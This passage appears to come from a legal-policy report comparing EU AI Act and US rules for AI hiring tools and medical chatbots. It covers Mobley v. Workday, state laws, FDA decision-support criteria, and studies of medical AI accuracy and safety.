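The rules give the least help to a company that builds on a small, genuinely open-source model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations. If the model doesn't count as general-purpose, its developer isn't subject to Article 53 and can use the open-source exemption in Article 25(4). The company must then rely on its own tests to learn about the model. It therefore has good reason to check a model's legal status, as well as its performance, before choosing it for medical use.

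CERRE points out that a company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud provider but none with the model's developer or the firm that supplied the training data. The company may therefore have to request information through an intermediary that doesn't have it. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could help. CERRE also warns that suppliers may stop offering their models for high-risk products if the duties seem excessive or too uncertain. This concern is realistic because a developer can refuse a medical customer more easily than it can answer detailed questions about its training data.

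### When a developer withholds information

Authorities can now fine a supplier that withholds the help Article 25 requires. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that parliamentary officials had agreed in March to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable, and the final law includes both changes.

A company can also complain to the AI Office if a model provider breaches Article 53. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate the model and fine the provider up to the same maximum as under Article 25.

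If Google doesn't explain a weakness in MedGemma, the company still has to show that its diagnostic software is accurate and safe, and a fine for Google two years later would not get the product certified. The company can test for the weakness itself, limit the product to uses where it has enough evidence, or choose another model.

The Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with other rules, so for medical devices the duty to cooperate starts on 2 August 2028, the same day a new diagnostic product must meet the high-risk requirements. A company that waits for a legal right to the information will get it too late to use it. It should put its questions into a contract now, along with a requirement to announce new model versions and newly discovered failures.

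### Updating the product after certification

After certification, a change to the software is a *substantial modification* if it wasn't foreseen in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The product then needs a new assessment.

Schnurr takes a rule of thumb from the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guidance on EU product law. A change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, so that new protective measures are needed. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but it is much harder to show that retraining a language model on data from heart patients didn't change its answers about kidney patients.

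Schnurr's examples of ambiguous changes to a hiring tool apply just as well to medical software:

- *Retraining on new data.* The company retrains the model every year on the latest twelve months of records. The data is of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups of patients. If it falls for women over 70, the average may still look fine.
- *Changing a threshold.* A hospital uses the settings menu to raise the score at which the software warns of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff get fewer false alarms and miss more real cases, although nobody has changed the code or the model.
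- *Replacing the underlying model.* The company moves from MedGemma 1 to MedGemma 1.5. It has to fine-tune the new model from the beginning, and its old test results belong to a model it has stopped using.

The threshold change is the easiest to plan for, because the company can test every setting the menu allows and block the rest. If it leaves untested settings available, a hospital that chooses one may make a substantial modification and become the provider. Replacing the model is the hardest to plan for. It can be more than a minor change to the diagnostic software even if Google regards version 1.5 as a continuation of the same model. The Commission takes a similarly broad view of a model's lifecycle when it applies the documentation rules, but that doesn't settle whether the diagnostic software has changed substantially.

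### Planning changes in advance

The company can avoid many repeat assessments by describing future changes in the first one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a plan should help with yearly retraining even if the software doesn't learn between updates.

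As with the CV ranker, the plan should list the tests each new version must pass. For medical software, it should also specify which data the company may add, how far accuracy may fall for any group of patients, and when the company must return to the previous version. Schnurr stresses that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. If a retrained version fails the agreed test for older women, the plan no longer covers that version.

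A plan for replacing the underlying model can specify the tests, but nobody can predict the results for a model that doesn't exist yet. The Act doesn't settle whether such a plan is enough. A notified body may accept one for a newer version from the same model family but still want to see the test results before release.

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, similar to existing guidance on software changes in medical devices. He also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. These checks would be worth the extra work for medical software. If ten yearly updates each reduce the share of cancers detected by half a percentage point, no single update looks harmful, but the last version misses five more cancers in every hundred than the original.

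Even a good plan usually covers only one company's product. In the earlier example of a hospital with four connected systems, the first vendor had planned its update to the surgical risk score, but the new scores could still delay an alarm on the ward.

A change plan for the risk score should therefore list the other products that use it and require notice before the scores change. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks would also show which patients move into a different risk group. Article 25(4) might give the maker of the ward system a right to notice, because its product uses the score. But if the hospital connected the systems itself, the vendors may not know about each other, so the hospital has to ask for advance notice in its purchasing contracts.

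### Products that are already on the market

If the company's diagnostic software is on the market before 2 August 2028, Article 111(2) exempts it until there are "significant changes" in its design. Recital 39 of the Omnibus is less clear, because it says that sales may continue as long as the design "remains unchanged" but then also refers to a significant change. Only the article is binding, so correcting a spelling mistake in a menu shouldn't end the exemption. It is an open question whether yearly retraining would.

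A change plan may be less useful here than it is for a newly certified product. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, but Article 111(2) contains no such exclusion. An older product has also never had a conformity assessment under the AI Act in which its maker could have planned changes. The company could cite plans in its medical device file, and an authority might accept them as evidence that a change is minor, but the authority wouldn't have to.

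The rule gives companies a reason to release their newest version just before the deadline and then leave it unchanged. Patients could be worse off if a better model becomes available in 2029 and a company keeps the old one to stay exempt. Medical device law still requires the company to correct safety problems, but not to adopt every improvement.

For software intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the software hasn't changed. Many European hospitals are publicly run, and Article 111(2) doesn't specify whether they count as public authorities. A company that sells to them would be sensible to treat 2030 as its deadline and to start collecting the test results and information from its model supplier well before then.

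## The same tools under United States law

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk class. Hiring tools such as CV rankers fall under general discrimination law and a handful of state and city rules on automated decisions. Medical tools such as chatbots fall under federal device law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, but only if they count as devices.

For hiring, the main difference is timing. The AI Act will require the provider to assess the ranker before selling it. American discrimination law mostly lets the provider sell it straight away and lets rejected applicants sue afterwards. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

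### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also blames the software for blocking him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

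The case relies on *disparate impact*, the rule that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it. Applicants don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which would be very hard with software. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private individuals can still bring them.

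Mobley's first problem was that federal discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not hiring for any of the jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let an amended version go ahead that July, because the federal statutes also cover an employer's *agents*. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring by letting it reject some applicants and advance others. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only applies the filter a recruiter sets and doesn't make its maker an agent. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

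That ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations would be enough if he could prove them. Still, it increases the legal risk for the maker of a CV ranker, whose product does what the judge described. The developer of the language model inside the ranker is safer, because no employer has delegated anything to it, but the court has not considered that situation.

On 16 May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide *collective action* on the age claim, which covers applicants aged 40 and over. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition. More than 15,000 people have joined. Preliminary certification let the lawyers notify possible members, but it was not a finding that the software discriminates.

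The case grew again in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that claims under California law can proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. Applicants from other states may therefore also be able to rely on California law.

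Workday is now trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it says would "sweep in millions of applicants" over six years. In the other, it asks the judge to dissolve the age collective. Its main arguments are:

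- recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent;
- the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on;
- for most of the 15,000 people, "there is no evidence" that the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all;
- applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned a feature on and from nearly 500 that had not.

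The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people joined this case after employers had rejected or ignored them. Their accounts would contain many rejections whether or not the software was biased. To measure an effect, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants succeed with and without the features. But Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it.

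Leaving the matter to lawsuits has a drawback. Three years into the case, the applicants' expert has been unable to test the software for age bias, and no law required anyone to collect applicants' ages when the features went on sale.

The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If the judge dissolves the collective, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people would do that over one unsuccessful job application.

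### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado comes closest to the EU's approach of assigning duties in advance, though it has moved away from that approach. Its first AI law, from 2024, required companies that used systems classed as "high-risk" to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed he would not enforce it over the summer.

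On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the high-risk class and concentrates on transparency. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a job, housing, credit, health care or certain other services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A CV ranker clearly meets this test, and a recruiter's approval doesn't exempt it. The European Commission takes the same position on this point. However, the Colorado law covers only jobs with an employer-employee relationship, so it doesn't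 apply to a tool that ranks freelancers.

The law binds both the *developer* who sells the tool and the *deployer* who uses it. The developer must tell deployers about:

- intended uses and known harmful ones;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- known limitations;
- how to monitor the tool and review its output.

The employer must tell applicants before it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, such as a mistaken graduation date but not a low score, and request a human review.

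The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence (for a CV ranker, the CV itself) and "not default to the system output". But the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one that has rejected 580 of 600 applicants will probably argue that 580 reviews would exceed that limit.

The law doesn't require anyone to test the tool for bias, which is its largest difference from both the AI Act and Colorado's original law. It does change who pays if the tool discriminates, because a court can hold the developer and the employer liable under existing discrimination law in proportion to their fault. Contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own conduct to the other, including terms in a vendor's licence, are generally void.

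Colorado's law also settles two questions that are still open in Europe. An employer that builds a ranker only for its own use is not a developer under Colorado law, though it would be a provider under the AI Act. Colorado also exempts a chat assistant that answers questions or generates content if nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them.

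This is far easier to apply than the Commission's paragraph 12, but it is still ambiguous. The first condition refers to "a person" rather than the developer, so an employer whose head of HR sets up the assistant to compare candidates has arguably configured it for hiring and lost the exemption. A developer whose policy allows hiring uses under human review doesn't meet the second condition, because its policy doesn't prohibit them. The law generally doesn't apply if recruiters only use the assistant to summarise CVs, without a score, ranking or recommendation that influences the result.

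Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Its concern about timing is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only shortly before January.

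### California, Illinois and New York City

California has two sets of rules that are easy to confuse. The first, under its privacy law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's statute. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

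Whether this covers a CV ranker depends on what the recruiters do. A human is involved for the 20 candidates whose CVs the recruiters read, but the ranking seems to decide the outcome for the 580 whose CVs nobody opens, and a sceptical regulator could well say so.

A business under these rules must tell applicants in advance how the tool works and let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer could hardly show this without testing the tool, so the exception gives it a reason to test even though the rules don't require it.

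The second set comes from the California Civil Rights Council and has applied since 1 October 2025. It confirms that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, including ones that only assist a human decision. It applies to employers with at least five employees, and its definition of an agent can include a vendor that screens applicants for them. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether the employer ran one, how good it was and how the employer responded to the results.

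Illinois has a shorter rule, HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance site. An employer violates the act if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or employment, or uses postcodes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. It must also give notice that it uses AI in recruitment or employment. The notice provision mentions only "employees", although the law also covers recruitment. The law places these duties on employers, sets no separate duties for developers and requires no test.

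New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws that requires a bias test before use. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year by comparing selection rates for different groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law binds employers and employment agencies but not vendors, although a vendor can commission an audit for its customers.

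The city has narrowed the law by defining a covered tool as one whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can therefore skip the audit by deciding that its recruiters give the ranking slightly less weight than the interview. People outside the company cannot easily check how the recruiters weigh the two.

The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills, but a December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

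| Rules | Who has the duties | Notice to applicants | Bias test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer and employer | Before use and after rejection | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Larger businesses that use the tool without real human involvement | Before use | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
| California employment rules | Employers and their agents | None specific to AI | Not required, but relevant in court | 1 October 2025 |
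| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Yes, though the text says "employees" | Not required | 1 January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Ten business days before use | Independent audit every year | Enforced since July 2023 |

Connecticut has joined them with SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026. Mills reports that employers there can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim and calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. Colorado's statute has much the same rule and also applies it to developers, so Connecticut's provision won't be unusual for long.

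### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that sell hiring software nationwide would prefer one set of rules, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from making their own. When federal law displaces state law, it is called *pre-emption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's law by name.

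An executive order can't repeal a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported in June that the federal bill to override state laws was stuck in committee. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both the Colorado and the California rules to start on 1 January.

Even if a bill to block state AI rules passed, it might not help Workday much. Mobley's federal claims rest on decades-old discrimination statutes that don't mention AI, so the new law would leave those claims in place. Vendors could then have fewer duties to document their tools but face the same risk of a lawsuit.

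### The four criteria for medical software

In medicine, federal law matters most. Software is a device in the United States if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose, much as in the EU. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that would otherwise count. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance of 29 January that replaced a version from three weeks earlier, explains the exclusion for software that helps health professionals make decisions. The software must meet all four criteria:

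1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on samples, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

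Under United States law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets certain statutory criteria, and its maker needs no permission from the FDA to sell it. The EU has no equivalent exclusion.

### A language model that advises a doctor

The diagnostic adviser from the European examples can meet the first criterion as long as it works with text. The FDA accepts occasional measurements, such as a blood pressure reading at an appointment, but not an ECG waveform or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Most current models can also read photographs, and a snapshot of a rash counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the patient took it for some other reason. The maker would have to block such uploads or accept that the image-analysis function is a device.

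The second criterion is about where the information comes from. The March 2026 slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) list symptoms, some test results, discharge summaries, textbooks and clinical guidelines as medical information. They also give the example of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis. Such software can avoid FDA enforcement unless it relies on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A language model that retrieves and cites a current guideline therefore has a reasonable case, and a much stronger one than a model that answers from what it absorbed in training.

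The FDA relaxed its approach to the third criterion in January. Software meets it by offering the doctor options, such as a ranked list of possible diagnoses, but fails if it gives one specific diagnosis or instruction. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 guidance clearly treated software that gave a single answer as a device. The new version keeps the general rule, but the FDA will use *enforcement discretion* if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the software is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it.

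*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, notes that some of the new examples could affect language models that summarise records. One example in the Faruq and Deoras slides closely fits a diagnostic chatbot. The software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to give a doctor several possible diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are highly improbable.

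The maker has to know in advance that the model will give a single answer only when the alternatives are improbable. This is hard to know because a language model can present a doubtful diagnosis as certain, and the maker can't review each answer before the doctor reads it. Always prompting the model for several options would be safer legally, and probably clinically too.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, what data the algorithm relies on, and what is unknown about the patient. A company that licenses a general-purpose model may not know what data its developer used, and the model's explanations are no more reliable than the CV ranker's justifications. Citations are more useful, because a doctor can open the cited guideline and check whether it supports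 the diagnosis.

The doctor also needs time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The FDA worries about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and considers it worse in urgent situations. In one of its examples, the FDA does not enforce its device requirements against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it oversees the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that alerts staff to sepsis or a stroke is also a device. A model that suggests diagnoses during a family doctor's appointments therefore has a much better chance of exemption than the same model in an emergency department.

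### A language model that advises a patient

If the maker sells the same model to patients, the model can still meet the first two criteria but not the other two. The statute refers to a health professional, which a patient is not, and no one with medical training reviews the basis for the advice.

Even without the exemption, the chatbot is a device only if it has a medical purpose. The Cures Act separately excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, so a wellness-coaching chatbot can stay outside device law. As in Europe, the status of ChatGPT Health depends on whether its advertised uses contradict OpenAI's disclaimer.

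A symptom checker is harder to keep outside device law, but it may still avoid most of the rules. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to patient software, including those under which it doesn't enforce device requirements for some functions. Under its policy on mobile medical apps, those functions include using a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. It is uncertain whether this covers a language model that asks open questions and adapts its advice. The policy describes a far more predictable product, so a chatbot may not qualify even if it ends with the same advice.

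### Has the FDA authorised one?

In 2024 the FDA's public list of AI devices still stated that the agency had authorised none that ran on a large language model. It isn't clear that this has changed. The closest recent example is a chest X-ray tool that the FDA cleared in September 2026. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray platforms derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its developers trained it on X-ray images, and it finds abnormalities such as lung nodules, which is a very different task from discussing symptoms as a chatbot does.

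The tool received a *510(k) clearance*, for which a manufacturer normally shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A chatbot that can discuss any disease has few obvious predecessors for this comparison. Clearance is also weak evidence that patients do better. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

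On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of generative products, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's basic idea of grading devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. On that scale, a chatbot that explains hay fever to a patient would rank far below one that orders drugs.

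PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether some devices should have to show competence in their clinical tasks. According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), the FDA's paper had drawn hundreds of comments by early November, but it doesn't change any rules yet.

Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal approach in which developers release medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. It is a brief secondary account, so it is better evidence of the direction of policy than of which products qualify. If the account is right, the number of authorised devices will be a poor guide to how many patients are using medical AI.

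### Where Europe and the United States disagree

| Product | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranker whose shortlist a recruiter approves | High-risk | No general assessment before sale; duties vary by state and city |
| Tool that ranks freelancers | High-risk | Outside Colorado's law |
| Text-only diagnostic adviser for doctors | High-risk | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Symptom checker for patients | High-risk | Probably a device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
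| Sepsis alert for hospital staff | High-risk | A device under FDA oversight |

European and American law differ most clearly on the diagnostic adviser. European device law covers it because a doctor uses its output to make decisions, while American law can exempt it because the doctor makes the decision and can check the output first. A product like Prof. Valmed, a class IIb device in the EU, might need no authorisation in the United States if it met the four criteria.

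United States law has no single rule on how human involvement affects hiring tools. Colorado treats a ranking that a recruiter approves much as the European Commission does. California's privacy rules and New York City's law may not apply if people have enough influence on the decision. In the Workday case, the company points to recruiters' decisions to argue that it was not anyone's agent.

Several American exemptions can also apply to the same tool. Suppose a hospital in Colorado gives its doctors a text-based diagnostic adviser that meets the FDA's four criteria, so it isn't a device and federal device law doesn't apply. Colorado's new law exempts hospitals that federal health privacy law covers, except when they use AI for employment decisions. Under the Colorado law, the hospital would have to give its patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. If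 it used a CV ranker to hire those doctors, it would have to notify every applicant, explain each rejection and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

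## Testing medical advice for errors before release

Before a high-risk medical chatbot goes on sale in the EU, its provider has to test it for wrong and dangerous advice. Neither the AI Act nor device law sets a limit on errors, so the provider has to choose one and justify it. The provider also has to choose the tests, and that choice can affect the result as much as the chatbot does. For example, a model can name the right illness in nearly every written case and still be of little use to the people who consult it.

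### What the law requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to test the system before release, and during development as appropriate, against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit its intended purpose. For a symptom checker, one threshold might be that it sends at least 98% of emergency patients to hospital. Setting the threshold first stops the provider from choosing one that its results already meet. The provider must also judge whether the risk that remains after all its safety measures is acceptable.

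Under Article 15, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from "interaction with natural persons". The provider therefore arguably has to account for patients who forget to mention a symptom.

The MDR also requires clinical evidence, and the manufacturer must specify and justify how much its product needs. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group divides the evidence for software into three parts: a scientific link between the output and the patient's condition, correct processing of the input, and useful results for the intended patients and users. A device for lay people must also work with the skills they have.

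The MDR requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study on people, mainly for implants and class III devices, and allows exceptions even for those. The maker of a class IIa symptom checker may be able to rely on published studies and existing patient data if its notified body agrees. Studies of an older chatbot would be weak evidence for a new one that runs on a different language model.

The AI Act has its own rules for trials in real-world conditions. Article 60, as originally adopted, covers systems with an Annex III use, such as software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. Its main conditions are:

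- the market surveillance authority must approve the trial plan, although 30 days of silence normally count as approval;
- participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time;
- the trial can last six months, with an extension of up to six more;
- qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output.

The last condition protects participants but limits what the trial can show. If a nurse corrects every bad recommendation, the provider learns how often the nurse had to step in, but not what a patient alone at home would have done. For a medical device, the provider must also follow the MDR's rules on clinical investigations, which include ethical review.

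A single legal maximum error rate would make little sense, because a wrong answer about hay fever matters far less than one about chest pain. But with no legal maximum, and no harmonised standard on accuracy yet, two companies could set very different limits for the same kind of product. A notified body would have to decide whether each company had justified its limit.

### Exam questions and scripted benchmarks

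The cheapest tests use written questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US medical licensing questions in a comparison in *Nature Medicine*. Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart. An exam question also supplies every relevant fact and asks for one answer, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom.

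Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, made the task more realistic by revealing 29 published cases step by step to 21 models. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but all of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions a doctor should still consider. A test that scores only the final diagnosis would not detect this weakness.

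HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses 5,000 conversations instead of exam questions. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks which ones a reply meets. The conversations cover far more of what a chatbot does, including how it handles emergencies. However, the tested model writes only the final reply in each conversation, so HealthBench can't show whether the patient would understand or follow it. A model can also score well overall despite giving a few dangerous answers.

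Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured dangerous answers directly. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered the details to protect patients. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. A model made a severe error if it recommended an action that all the raters considered severely harmful, or left out one that they all considered severely harmful to omit.

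Twenty language models and four specialised clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are easy to overlook because an answer that leaves out a vital blood test can read as well as a complete one. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

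In one case, a patient had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described continuing cautiously as reasonable, with other drugs beforehand and a slower infusion. Both answers were fluent and organised, so only a reader who knew the guidance on such reactions would have seen that the second was dangerous.

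The percentages don't show how many patients would come to harm. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so ordinary questions might produce fewer errors.

Benchmarks can even give opposite results about which type of product is better. Wu and colleagues found that the clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, made fewer severe errors than general models. In the comparison EMARKETER reports, general models beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate on all three tests. The studies measured different things, so both results may be right. But a provider could pick whichever benchmark makes its product look best, so it should also have to justify its choice.

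Automated grading needs checking too. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which different AI graders showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. Wu and colleagues gave their grader a narrower task, matching the actions in an answer to the doctors' list, and it agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. A provider that wants to automate its grading should therefore have the grader check whether an answer recommends a specific action, such as an ECG, rather than rate the answer's safety from one to ten.

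The provider also has to test the finished product. When Wu and colleagues typed a subset of the cases into clinical products by hand, the results were worse than through the API in every comparison they could make. The tests were run on different dates, which may explain some of the gap. Still, patients use the app, so the accuracy figure in its instructions should come from tests of the app.

### The Oxford trial with members of the public

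None of these benchmarks includes a patient who has to decide what to type and what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both decisions with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios on conditions ranging from the common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

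Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each participant did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

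The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later checked what the models had told the participants:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group, which worked without the chatbots, did about equally well on the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

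The exchange between users and models broke down at two points. First, users often didn't give the models the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The missing information helps explain why the models named a relevant condition in over 90% of cases when tested alone but in only about 70% of conversations.

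Second, users often didn't adopt a correct suggestion when they got one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

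The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. But the control group imagined the same symptoms and did better at naming conditions, so the artificial setting can't easily explain that difference.

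These results suggest changes a provider could make to the product as well as the model. The chatbot could ask for missing facts before giving advice, then make one clear recommendation about where to seek care instead of listing several possible illnesses. The provider would need another trial with users to find out whether this works.

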